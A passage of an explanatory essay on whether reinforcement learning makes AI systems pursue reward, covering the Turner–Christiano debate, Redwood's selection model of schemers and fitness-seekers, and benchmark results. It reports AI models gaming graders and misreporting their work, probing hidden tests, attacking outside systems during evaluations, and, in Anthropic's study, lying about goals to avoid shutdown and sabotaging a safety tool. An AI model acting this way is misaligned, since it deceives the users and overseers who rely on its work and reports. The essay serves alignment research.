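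In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the dogmas, though they concede that it hardly deserves the name. Their criticism builds on the theorem above, which Abel co-authored. Expressing a goal as a one-step reward function forces the goal to obey all five conditions. Completeness requires comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast, though some philosophers think such pairs have no common measure. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk. Abel and his colleagues want researchers to know what they give up by using rewards, but don't ask them to abandon rewards.

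Another of their criticisms, more relevant to the textbook sentence, is that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of the environment but not of the agent. The environment model, the Markov decision process, specifies states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. So in "agents maximize reward", the mathematics defines "reward" exactly but leaves "agents" undefined, which partly explains why competent people read the sentence differently.

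Abel and colleagues also object to treating learning as a search that stops when it finds a solution. They quote Sutton and Barto's remark that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". That fairly describes the whole system when learning never stops, but it fits a language model with frozen parameters much less well.

### What the objective predicts

The best argument for keeping the sentence is that we can predict the direction of training from the training objective, without looking inside the network. If a grader gives longer answers higher scores, we should expect longer answers. If five unit tests decide the score, we should expect code that passes those five tests more often. Anyone who prefers to talk about reinforcement needs the same information about the grader to make the same forecast. These forecasts are useful, though they describe only tendencies,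 as the unvisited depot shows.

The objective doesn't favor any policy over another that earns the same return. Suppose a fraction ε of the training mazes have blue doors and red decoys. A policy that always reaches the door has J = 1, and one that always goes to the red object has J = 1 − ε. With ε = 0 they tie, and other factors, such as which feature the network learns more easily, determine the outcome. With ε = 0.02 the door-seeker has a small advantage. This case is similar to the experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a policy with 2% of the coins moved.

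But a third policy, which works out what earns reward and does it, also has J = 1 for every ε, so adding blue doors can't distinguish it from the policy that goes to doors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other candidates, such as a system that wants each of its actions reinforced, or one that wants the developers to deploy it.

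## The case that some trained systems do come to pursue reward

A policy that works out what earns reward and a policy that does the task get the same return as long as the grader never makes a mistake. Real graders often make mistakes, and the best-known argument that training will produce reward-seeking systems starts from those mistakes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, made the argument in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent, the procedure that trains a system through many small changes to its parameters, to arrive at the better-scoring habit over time.

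Suppose human raters slightly prefer confident answers. A model that tries to please the raters will then score slightly higher than one that tries to be accurate, because the accurate model loses some reward whenever it admits doubt. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought small gaps like this between reward and the task mattered more than rare, large ones. If reward matches the task everywhere except that the system could score enormously by seizing control of the reward, he found it plausible that the system would learn the task and not pursue the exception. He found that much less plausible if the system can almost always do slightly better by choosing whichever action will get the highest score from the human. Such a system doesn't have to come across anything as rare as the recycling depot.

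A toy calculation gives a feel for the sizes involved. With probability q, a policy begins an episode by working out what the grader will reward, and then does that. Otherwise it just does the task. In a fraction ε of episodes only the grader-following approach earns the reward of 1, and in the rest both approaches earn it. Then

J = q + (1 − q)(1 − ε)

and if a single logit sets q, the average policy gradient update to that logit is α · ε · q · (1 − q).

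When ε = 0, training doesn't push q in either direction. With any gap, q rises unless it starts at exactly zero, in which case it stays there. With α = 1 and a gap of 2%, a policy that starts at q = 0.01 needs about 5,400 updates to reach 0.5. With a gap of 20%, it needs about 540. If the policy starts at q = 0.0001 instead, it needs about 500,000 updates with the 2% gap.

The toy model leaves out a lot, including other habits that could earn the same extra reward, but it separates two quantities that people tend to argue about together. Christiano and Finnveden mostly discuss ε, which is above zero for nearly any real grader. Turner's 2022 argument is mostly about the starting value of q, which he thought would be close to zero because a system learning to put away trash has no reason to think about reward.

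### What the evolution analogy shows

Turner answered that selection arguments of this kind prove too much. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an organism's genes spread through its own descendants and its relatives', but people mostly don't aim at it. So "we select for X" doesn't imply "we get something that pursues X". And as with the robot's red bin, selection favours pursuing whatever always comes with reward as strongly as it favours pursuing reward itself.

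The word "always" matters because, in the toy calculation, selection is neutral between the task and the reward only at ε = 0. Christiano made the same objection in a reply to Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner. Christiano said that limited exploration could plausibly leave a system with the task as its goal only if the reward function matched the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

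Christiano also doubted the analogy with evolution. He thought humans do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he expected further selection to make it stronger. Byrnes objected instead that genetic fitness is the wrong thing to compare, because what trains a person within a lifetime is the brain's own reward signal, which involves hunger, sex and friendship. People don't single-mindedly pursue that signal either, which would support Turner's argument. But Christiano thought human brains do too much besides learning from reward for this to be good evidence. Fear of death, he said, didn't look like the product of learning from an internal reward. Byrnes replied that the code for an artificial reinforcement learner also does a lot besides that, and people still call it a reinforcement learner.

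The analogy to evolution refutes the claim that selection for reward must produce a reward-seeker, which is all Turner strictly needed. It gives very little help in estimating how likely a reward-seeker is, because evolution had to work through genes on creatures that had no concept of genetic fitness.

Christiano thought the burden of proof lay with Turner. He argued that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it, though complications are possible. He asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, an early large language model, came to represent the meanings of words when it could have relied only on statistical associations between them. Turner replied that learning to predict text supplies an exact gradient towards the right answer, which reinforcement learning does not. He said a policy learning mazes has to distinguish exits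 from walls to turn correctly, but it needn't represent the computer register that records the reward. This answer is good for mazes but weaker for a model trained to write what a human rater likes, because a representation of the rater's preferences is directly useful for choosing the next word.

Ajeya Cotra's *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an experiment that would help the sceptics. They would show that a pretrained model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will do some other particular thing, such as approach purple objects, because purple-seeking is more natural for gradient descent to find. Cotra expects most people to think such a result would be very hard to get. CoinRun doesn't qualify, since running right earned full reward throughout training. It's fair to ask for this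 result from someone who says training will pass over a habit that earns more reward. The experiment wouldn't test Turner's main argument, though, because its model can already recognise red before the rewards begin, and he was writing about systems that had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen.

Byrnes took a position between the two. He wrote that if reward and task go together in the first few examples, a system might come to pursue the task, the reward, or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Training need not produce the policy with the slightly higher score, because other features of training, such as regularization (a penalty that discourages large parameters), can favour a lower-scoring one. He suggested softening Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily" do so, which is much easier to defend but gives up the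 prediction that made the essay controversial.

Byrnes and Turner both thought that a system could end up protecting the goals it already had, as a person might refuse to try cocaine for fear of liking it. Daniel Filan wrote a story of how this could happen, and Turner approved it. In it, training on human approval first reinforces honest and helpful behaviour. When the system later realises that tricking the human would also earn reward, it avoids coming anywhere near a trick, so training never reinforces one. Filan himself doubted the story, because complicated environments reward the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that habit would push the system towards the tricks it was supposed to avoid.

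### Planners, and networks that learn to plan

For some systems the question has an easy answer. A planner with a model of its environment chooses its action by something like

a\* = argmaxₐ E[ r̂₁ + γ · r̂₂ + γ² · r̂₃ + … | a ]

where r̂ is the reward it predicts at each step, E is the average over what it thinks may happen, and argmax picks the action with the highest total. Predicted reward is an input to the choice. In the policy gradient formula, by contrast, π(a|s) contains no reward at all. A planner of this kind pursues reward by construction, or at any rate pursues its own prediction of reward, which may be wrong. If someone trained one on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right, it could well learn to predict reward at the wall and run there.

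Turner and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagree about whether even AlphaZero pursues reward. Its predecessor AlphaGo looked ahead by repeatedly picking the move with the highest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where Q is the average estimated outcome of the positions that follow and u is a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. Turner thinks most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network that estimates those outcomes, and the network may have learned to value something that merely used to accompany winning, such as captured pieces. Gwern replied that the search corrects such errors because, if it goes deep enough, it reaches finished games, which have a real result. He pointed out that programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, since their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. He is right about unlimited search, but in an actual game the search stops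 early, and the program then chooses a move using both real results and the network's estimates.

Developers can also add a search to a language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The system as a whole searches for reward, although the network that wrote the responses might not represent reward.

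Turner argued that an agent that understood its own training might avoid reward to protect its current goals. He imagined an agent trained to collect raspberries, worth 1 each, facing a maze with a blueberry worth 100. It might stay out of the maze because eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that wants blueberries. Jacob Cannell found this bizarre, since an agent that can foresee that change can also foresee the reward. He bet that EfficientZero, an existing planning algorithm, would go for the blueberry. Turner answered that people noticed vices were habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain. Neither ran the experiment. Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, which picks actions by predicted reward. Turner's agent picks actions by what it already values, so they disagree about which kind of agent training will build.

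Gwern objects more broadly to the 2023 note that limits Turner's essay to model-free policy gradient methods. He calls these systems a narrow and largely obsolete class that doesn't include humans or language models. That's partly unfair, since developers still mostly use policy gradients to train language models. But he also argues that Turner's claim fails even for these methods, because they can train a network that has learned to plan.

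His example is a game with two levers, one of which gives a reward. If REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs, the network behaves like the rover. After training stops, it keeps pulling the same lever even if someone swaps the two. The same algorithm can also train a recurrent network, which carries information from one choice to the next and receives its past rewards as an input, while the levers swap places many times. If the levers swap again after training, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other, although its parameters haven't changed.

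Switching becomes the better bet after five failures if, for example, the better lever gives a reward 70% of the time, the worse one 30%, and the odds that a swap has just happened start at 1 to 50. Each failure multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so they are still below even after four failures and about 1.4 to 1 after five. The frozen network has learned to act as if it did this calculation. If it also received a sign showing which lever was currently better, it could learn to follow the sign and switch without failing first.

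This makes it hard to maintain that policy gradients can't produce a reward-pursuing network, but it doesn't settle how often they do. The game has no task apart from getting reward, so we can't tell from it whether the network would prefer reward to a task. It also feeds past rewards to the network, which the standard set-up for language models does not, though a coding model that runs the unit tests and reads the results before its next attempt gets something close. Elsewhere Gwern has written that reward simply is the optimization target for humans and language models. The lever game supports only his more careful statement, that a model-free algorithm may learn something that optimizes reward and a model-based one may learn something that doesn't.

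### What pretraining changes

In 2022, Turner expected a low starting q because he thought a system would already care about trash by the time it learned what reward is, much as people care about their friends long before they learn about dopamine.

In 2025 he withdrew this argument, because a language model learns about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He said that in 2022 he had been picturing a robot that learns its values while a person presses a reward button, and that he hadn't deeply understood language models.

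Language models also differ from the robot because training can directly reinforce their reasoning. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and each word is an action that the policy samples. If a model writes "the tests probably only check sorted lists", writes code based on that guess and scores well, the policy gradient makes both the sentence and the code more likely. This can happen even if nothing inspects the reasoning and the model doesn't start out wanting reward. Volunteers who guess the purpose of an experiment tend to change their behaviour to suit it, and a model could do the same from background knowledge alone. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reasoning about graders became more common during the training of one experimental model.

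Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. One of his three reasons is models' prior knowledge of reward, which training can strengthen. Another is that language models are easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably get one by telling the model to prioritise reward and training it to comply. This second reason is little evidence about whether a reward optimizer would appear by accident.

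The remaining reason is what Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Pretraining text is full of stories and claims about clever AIs that will do anything for reward. If a model has learned this stereotype and represents itself as a clever AI, it may behave the same way. Turner raises this as a concern and doesn't claim that anyone has shown it to produce a reward optimizer. If he's right, sentences such as "agents maximize reward" in the training data could help cause the behavior they describe.

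He still holds that nothing in the definition of reward makes it an agent's goal. He also still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one, and experiments could prove that prediction wrong.

### Which motivations survive selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have tried to combine these positions in a framework they call the behavioural selection model. In this model, an AI's behaviour results from many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect what the AI does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. Training raises the influence of some patterns and lowers that of others, depending on the behaviour they cause.

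To predict which patterns win, they draw a graph of causes and effects. For a coding model it looks roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run outcomes

Deployment here means the period when the AI does useful work. For any possible motivation on the graph, one can ask whether an AI that pursued it competently would thereby increase that motivation's influence. For example, the number that the developers store in a log file sits on a side branch. Editing the log to raise this number would not increase the motivation's influence, since the training algorithm doesn't read the log. But the AI could also raise the number by passing more tests, and this would increase the motivation's influence because it raises the real reward too.

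Three sorts of motivation come out with the highest possible fitness:

1. Reward itself, or something very close to it on the graph, since reward is what determines influence.
2. A distant outcome that requires influence. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has reason to score well now, so that training leaves its goal alone and the developers put it to work. Alignment researchers call such a system a schemer.
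3. A well-balanced bundle of narrower drives, such as passing tests, pleasing the reward model, and hard-coding answers when a test is faulty.

Doing what the developers intended is on the list only if the reward is flawless, because an AI with that motivation loses reward wherever the grader is wrong. This is Christiano's argument, except that two other motivations score as well as reward-seeking. The model therefore supports his claim that training disfavours simply doing the task, but not the further conclusion that the AI will pursue reward.

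The graph doesn't determine which of the three is most likely. For that, Mallen and Shlegeris rely on what they call implicit priors, which work a little like prior probabilities in statistics. Far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are versions of reward-seeking, which is a reason to expect schemers. But a schemer has to keep reasoning about why reward serves its real goal. This reasoning takes time, and training may gradually remove it if it never changes the schemer's behaviour. Pretraining has a large effect too. They think many current models finish training without ever having tried some of the hacks that would have been rewarded, so these models stay closer to their pretrained behaviour than one would expect from the graph alone.

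Reward isn't the only target in its part of the graph, and Mallen calls the wider class fitness-seekers. One member wants high reward for the whole episode. Another wants only its current action reinforced, so it cares about the return from that action onwards,

Gₜ = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …

These two kinds behave identically in training when the only reward is undiscounted and comes at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models. Their behavior can differ under algorithms that limit how much one update can change an action's probability. A third kind pursues influence in deployment by any means that works.

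The differences matter once developers start looking for misaligned systems. Suppose they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed-off test. A system that pursues reward for the episode should accept, even though this exposes it. A system that pursues deployment should refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. If developers keep removing the models that accept, the remaining models may be better behaved or harder to catch. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker does in deployment when no one is computing a reward. Mallen guesses that many would act as though they might still be in training.

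One commenter questioned whether any general aim has an advantage over the bundle of drives. "Seek reward" is an extra thing for the network to learn, so it helps only if it makes the rest of the policy simpler. If it just replaces a rule like "do well on tests", the network could as easily learn that rule. Mallen and Shlegeris answer that a bundle does badly in new situations, where the AI has no habit to follow but does know what would score well. Every such situation strengthens the general aim, much as training on varied text strengthens general patterns at the expense of memorised passages. They concede that if developers use only a handful of different graders, one drive for each may be enough. So the likelihood of reward-seeking should depend a good deal on how varied the training is, and a developer can check that variety without looking inside the network.

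They also concede a problem closer to Turner's way of thinking. An AI that is caught and penalised for a particular hack early in training may never try it again, even if a subtler version would later have earned more reward than anything it does try. The graph treats every episode alike, so it can't represent that history. If a lot of training works this way, the order of a policy's experiences will predict its motivations better than the fitness of those motivations does.

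## What reward hacking in language models shows

Language models game their graders so often that people ask Turner whether reward is the policy's target after all. He drafted a post admitting that some of his 2022 predictions had failed, but then decided that the predictions and the new evidence concerned different things. He published that argument in 2025 instead.

Turner traces the confusion to 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues defined "reward hacking" broadly enough to cover both specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests, and reward optimization, which means raising the reward for its own sake. A model could optimize reward by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible value, or by searching, while it runs, for the text that its own reward model scores highest. His 2022 essay was about reward optimization, but he says what people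 have observed in language models is "basically pure specification gaming". He thinks few people would have taken reports of cheating models as evidence against him if everyone had called it specification gaming from the start.

He seems to be right about what the essay meant. Turner often cites the essay, but he didn't cite it in his reply to John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who complained that one of Turner's training stories didn't explain why the AI wouldn't game its specification.

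The two categories overlap because "specification gaming" describes what a model does, while "reward optimization" partly describes why. A model that hard-codes five answers because it expects reward for them is doing both. Turner accepts that a model can optimize reward without tampering, by choosing actions because they maximize reward. He also writes that nobody has experimental data on this kind of reward optimization or a reliable way to test why a model acted as it did. So the record of hard-coded tests shows that models rarely tamper, but it can't rule out that they choose actions to maximize reward.

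His definition of a reward optimizer raises another difficulty. Suppose one of the five tests for a sorting function contains a mistake, and the model is rewarded only if its function passes all five. A correct function fails the faulty test, but a function with a special case for that test passes all five. A model that writes the special case has chosen to get the reward rather than do the task correctly, and by his definition a reward optimizer reliably makes that choice.

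Turner's forecast avoids this problem by adding a condition. He predicts that nobody will publish a result in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces a model that makes this choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without being told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it, so special-casing a faulty test wouldn't count. This condition makes the forecast easier to judge, but a model could meet his definition of a reward optimizer without disproving the forecast.

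### Four readings of one sentence

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes produce sentences like "To get higher reward, I should do X". This looks like a confession, but Turner lists four things it could reflect:

1. Loose wording: the model uses "reward" to mean doing well.
2. Imitation: pretraining text describes AIs that reason about reward, and the model writes the same way.
3. Instrumental reasoning: the model wants reward because it helps with some other goal.
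4. Terminal valuing: the model wants reward for its own sake.

Suppose X is adding the special case for the faulty test. All four explanations lead to the same sentence and the same code, so we have to change the situation to tell them apart. If the wording is loose, the model should drop the special case once the user explains that the test is wrong, even if its score falls. If the model is imitating, it should add the special case less often when developers remove stories about reward-hungry AIs from its pretraining text. A model that wants reward in order to get deployed should forgo reward when taking it would lead to retraining. A model that values reward for its own sake should keep taking it in all three situations.

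Turner's 2022 argument was only about valuing reward for its own sake. Reasoning about reward as a means to another goal also counts as reward-seeking in the wider sense, so the sentence is weak evidence of it.

A model may cheat without writing such a sentence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, which require a model to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often didn't reason about a cheating action before taking it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.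 Some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

### How often models game their graders

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its users or developers don't want. In the data-entry setting, a model has to summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. A scoring script checks only that there are three entries, each with a summary of 200 to 500 characters. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script, and made up a summary of the missing article.

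In the sales setting, the model is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and the only valid sale would bring in about $30,000. It can reach the quota by recording a sale that breaks the rules, such as one the customer's chief executive hasn't yet approved. In two programming settings, one with easy problems and one with hard ones, a unit test expects the wrong output, much like the faulty sorting test. In two multiple-choice settings, the model can get a high score by choosing an incorrect or misaligned answer.

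The remaining two settings measure the difference in a model's behaviour between two conditions. A customer-service model might share a link for rating its performance less often with rude customers than with friendly ones. An email assistant might hide a message recommending a rival email assistant more often than one recommending a new Slack assistant. The researchers count any negative difference as zero, so random variation tends to push these two rates up.

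Every frontier model tested, all from 2025, gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did it least. But Turner calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet the worst corner-cutter among the deployed models he has used, so these rankings probably depend heavily on the tasks.

The study's most relevant result for the textbook sentence is a comparison within four pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the second model gamed specifications more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The next smallest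 was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to R1.

Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43% in the five non-coding settings and by 301%, to about four times its earlier level, in the three coding settings, which include data entry. Much of the training used maths and coding problems. One general aim of getting reward should raise the rate more evenly, so the increase looks more like the result of the bundle of narrower drives that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. Still, rates also rose in settings quite unlike the training tasks, so whatever the models learned wasn't confined to unit tests.

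Part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Before reinforcement learning, some models had trouble making any progress on the data-entry task, and a model has to be able to submit the three summaries before it can fake one. The researchers also couldn't see the training runs, so they don't know whether training had rewarded similar exploits or taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Anthropic has documented such a link in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it said special-cased coding problems partly because its training had rewarded special-casing.

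In AISI's tests of more recent models, every model tried to cheat some of the time, but cheating showed no clear trend with capability. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That is about 67 of the 475 runs per model reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

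In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This is much more extreme than hard-coding five answers, though the model may have been trying only to get the hidden string.

The newest figures vary widely between developers. In December, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker that includes a reward hacking benchmark. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the reward hacking rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own announcement lists slightly different OpenAI and Anthropic models as the best, with rates from 0.7% to 9.5%.

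Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't push every capable model towards frequent hacking. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce it, and OpenAI says its recent alignment improvements came partly from changes to grading. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though those flags cover other misaligned behaviour as well as reward hacking.

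A low rate of reward hacking is harder to interpret than a high one. A model may rarely hack because it simply does the task, or because it follows its grader and expects the grader to penalise hacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

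### GPT-5.6 Sol and its hidden tests

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

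The cheating made the measurement nearly useless. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate rises above 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

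The methods matter more for working out what the model was trying to achieve. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both times it was trying to learn what the grader would accept, which a habit of hard-coding doesn't require. This behavior comes close to the policy that works out what earns reward and then does it. But a model that badly wanted to finish the task, and cared little how, might do the same. METR also warns that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

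### What sets off a hack

To find out why models cheat, two researchers had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play a game against a strong computer opponent. One version was tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where a player needs four in a row to win. The model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could break into the game's files and award itself the win, or it could give up points for a hint showing the best move. The researchers varied how many points the hint required.

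A model that only maximized points would never buy a hint, because cheating lost it no points. All three models bought hints when the deduction was small and cheated more as it grew. When a hint took 11 points, which would leave the model with −1 even if it won, the three almost never bought one, though smaller models such as o3-mini often still did.

This result counts against two simple accounts of hacking. The three larger models weren't following a fixed habit, since their behavior changed with the number of points at stake. They also gave up points to avoid cheating, so they weren't simply maximizing points. Something besides the score influenced them, perhaps a reluctance to cheat or a belief that the user wouldn't like it, but the experiment can't identify which. The points also existed only in the prompt, and no training algorithm used them to update the models.

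The researchers then looked for the decision that led to a hack. They couldn't inspect the models' internals, because the companies that own them offer access only through an interface, so they replayed the games instead. For each action Aᵢ, they ran the model 20 times from just after the action and 20 times from just before it, then compared the outcomes:

importance of Aᵢ = E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

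Here m measures how often the model takes the hint rather than cheating, and E is the average over the replays. If o3 takes the hint in half the replays that start before an action and in a fifth of those that start after it, the action's importance is −0.3.

For o3, the turning point was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt always failed because the researchers had compiled the code into an unreadable form, yet o3 was more likely to cheat afterwards. It can't have learned anything useful about the opponent, so perhaps the attempt led it to look for other ways around the game. The evidence is thin because the researchers replayed only four of o3's games, and with 20 runs on each side, a difference in cheating rate below about 0.3 could plausibly be due to chance. They found no comparable turning point for GPT-5.

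Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. Telling o3 that it had lost, without having it play, had little effect.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether thinking for longer makes a model more or less likely to hack in the eight settings described earlier. Extra reasoning should give the model time to reconsider if hacking is an impulse, but help it carry out the hack if hacking is a plan. Overall, all six models hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and every model hacked less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models hacked as much or more with no reasoning at all.

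Simple instructions reduced hacking more than one would expect if models aimed only for a high score. When the researchers told models they could skip an impossible task, the rate of faked summaries in the data-entry setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Some of the hacking evidently happened because the model had no clearly acceptable way to fail. In the sales setting, telling models not to use a particular exploit brought rates close to zero.

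Both instructions had less effect in the two programming settings. A model that follows its grader could also obey such an instruction, treating it as evidence of what the grader will reward. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the information a model has about its grader while keeping the task the same.

### When a hack changes the rest of the model

"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (Anthropic, 2025) found that learning to hack can change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to test scores. Developers therefore can't treat hacking as only a quality problem, as they could if reward just made hacks more common. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments until it cheated.

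The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals, and pretend to be aligned, though the researchers hadn't trained or told it to deceive anyone. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it wrote a plausible lie about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it deliberately built a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

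After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, which would make the problem easy for developers to miss.

The researchers also changed the model's instructions during training. When they strictly forbade reward hacking and the model learned to hack anyway, it became much more misaligned. When they told it that hacking was allowed, a method they call inoculation prompting, it still learned to hack but showed far less of the other bad behaviour. They argue that permission to hack keeps the model from associating hacking with deception and sabotage.

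The policy gradient update shows how identical rewards could have such different effects. The instructions are part of the policy's input, so the same hack with the same reward gives a different update when the instructions change. As with the robot's red bin, the update strengthens whatever would have made the action more likely. If the instructions forbid hacking, that includes a general willingness to break rules. If they permit it, the model can hack while following instructions, so the reward need not strengthen that willingness.

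This is some of the best evidence for Turner's view that reward shapes a policy, but its size doesn't determine what the policy comes to value. The aim in the model's private reasoning was to hack servers, not to get reward, though this was only one sample, which Anthropic chose to publish. The study is still not very reassuring about safety, because the model became deceptive and destructive without any sign that reward was its main goal.

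The researchers had to supply hints to get the hacking started, so the study doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose when a model began to hack, and that it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked.

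The same study tried giving a model permission to hack in advance, by training it on made-up documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates, held to it when prompts pushed against it, and spoke more favourably of its own hacks. Yet this training did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. A model's stated opinion of hacking apparently matters less than the instructions in its prompt when it is rewarded. If so, developers who want to know how reward will shape a model's character need to look at its training prompts as well as its graders.

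### Models that want to solve the task

One commenter on Turner's 2025 post agreed that the evidence counts against models being pure reward optimizers but didn't find this very reassuring. The commenter wrote that models like o3 seem to want to solve the task, and will try strange things that training never specifically rewarded as long as the result counts as a solution. Changing the test code can count, because the standard is closer to what the grader would accept than to what the user meant.

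The commenter didn't think o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thought its drive to solve the task was probably limited to certain kinds of coding. But if this drive keeps growing as it did between GPT-3 and o3, models trained with reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer. Both would go to great lengths to get a result that satisfies the grader but not the user.

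*AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a hacking challenge in a pre-release test. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A system that pursues reward could have that interest, but so could one that wants to solve the challenge and treats the scorer as part of it.

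It can also be hard to distinguish specification gaming from reward tampering. A participant in the same discussion mentioned an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. This was tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera might. The commenter who drew this distinction preferred to call the timer an input, but admitted that there are borderline cases. The AI's motive could be the same under either description.

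A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, which raises the question of what developers would do differently if they knew which kind of system they had. One answer is that if the system pursued reward itself, it would be more urgent to protect the grader and less urgent to check whether training had produced some unrelated goal. The grader needs much the same protection during training from a system whose goal is to have its work count as solved. In deployment, such a system may still cheat whenever a user gives it something that looks like a test.

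## Tests of whether a language model follows its grader

A model that pursues what its developers want and a model that pursues its grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, and developers work hard to make sure it does. Faulty unit tests sometimes reward code the developers don't want, but a model's response to them is ambiguous evidence, because it might special-case a faulty test after inferring that the user wants the test to pass.

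Fixing the tests removes even that evidence, because a model that follows its grader then gets full marks by writing correct code. Researchers have therefore tried changing the information a model has about its grader, in the prompt and, more recently, in its background knowledge.

### Hints in the prompt

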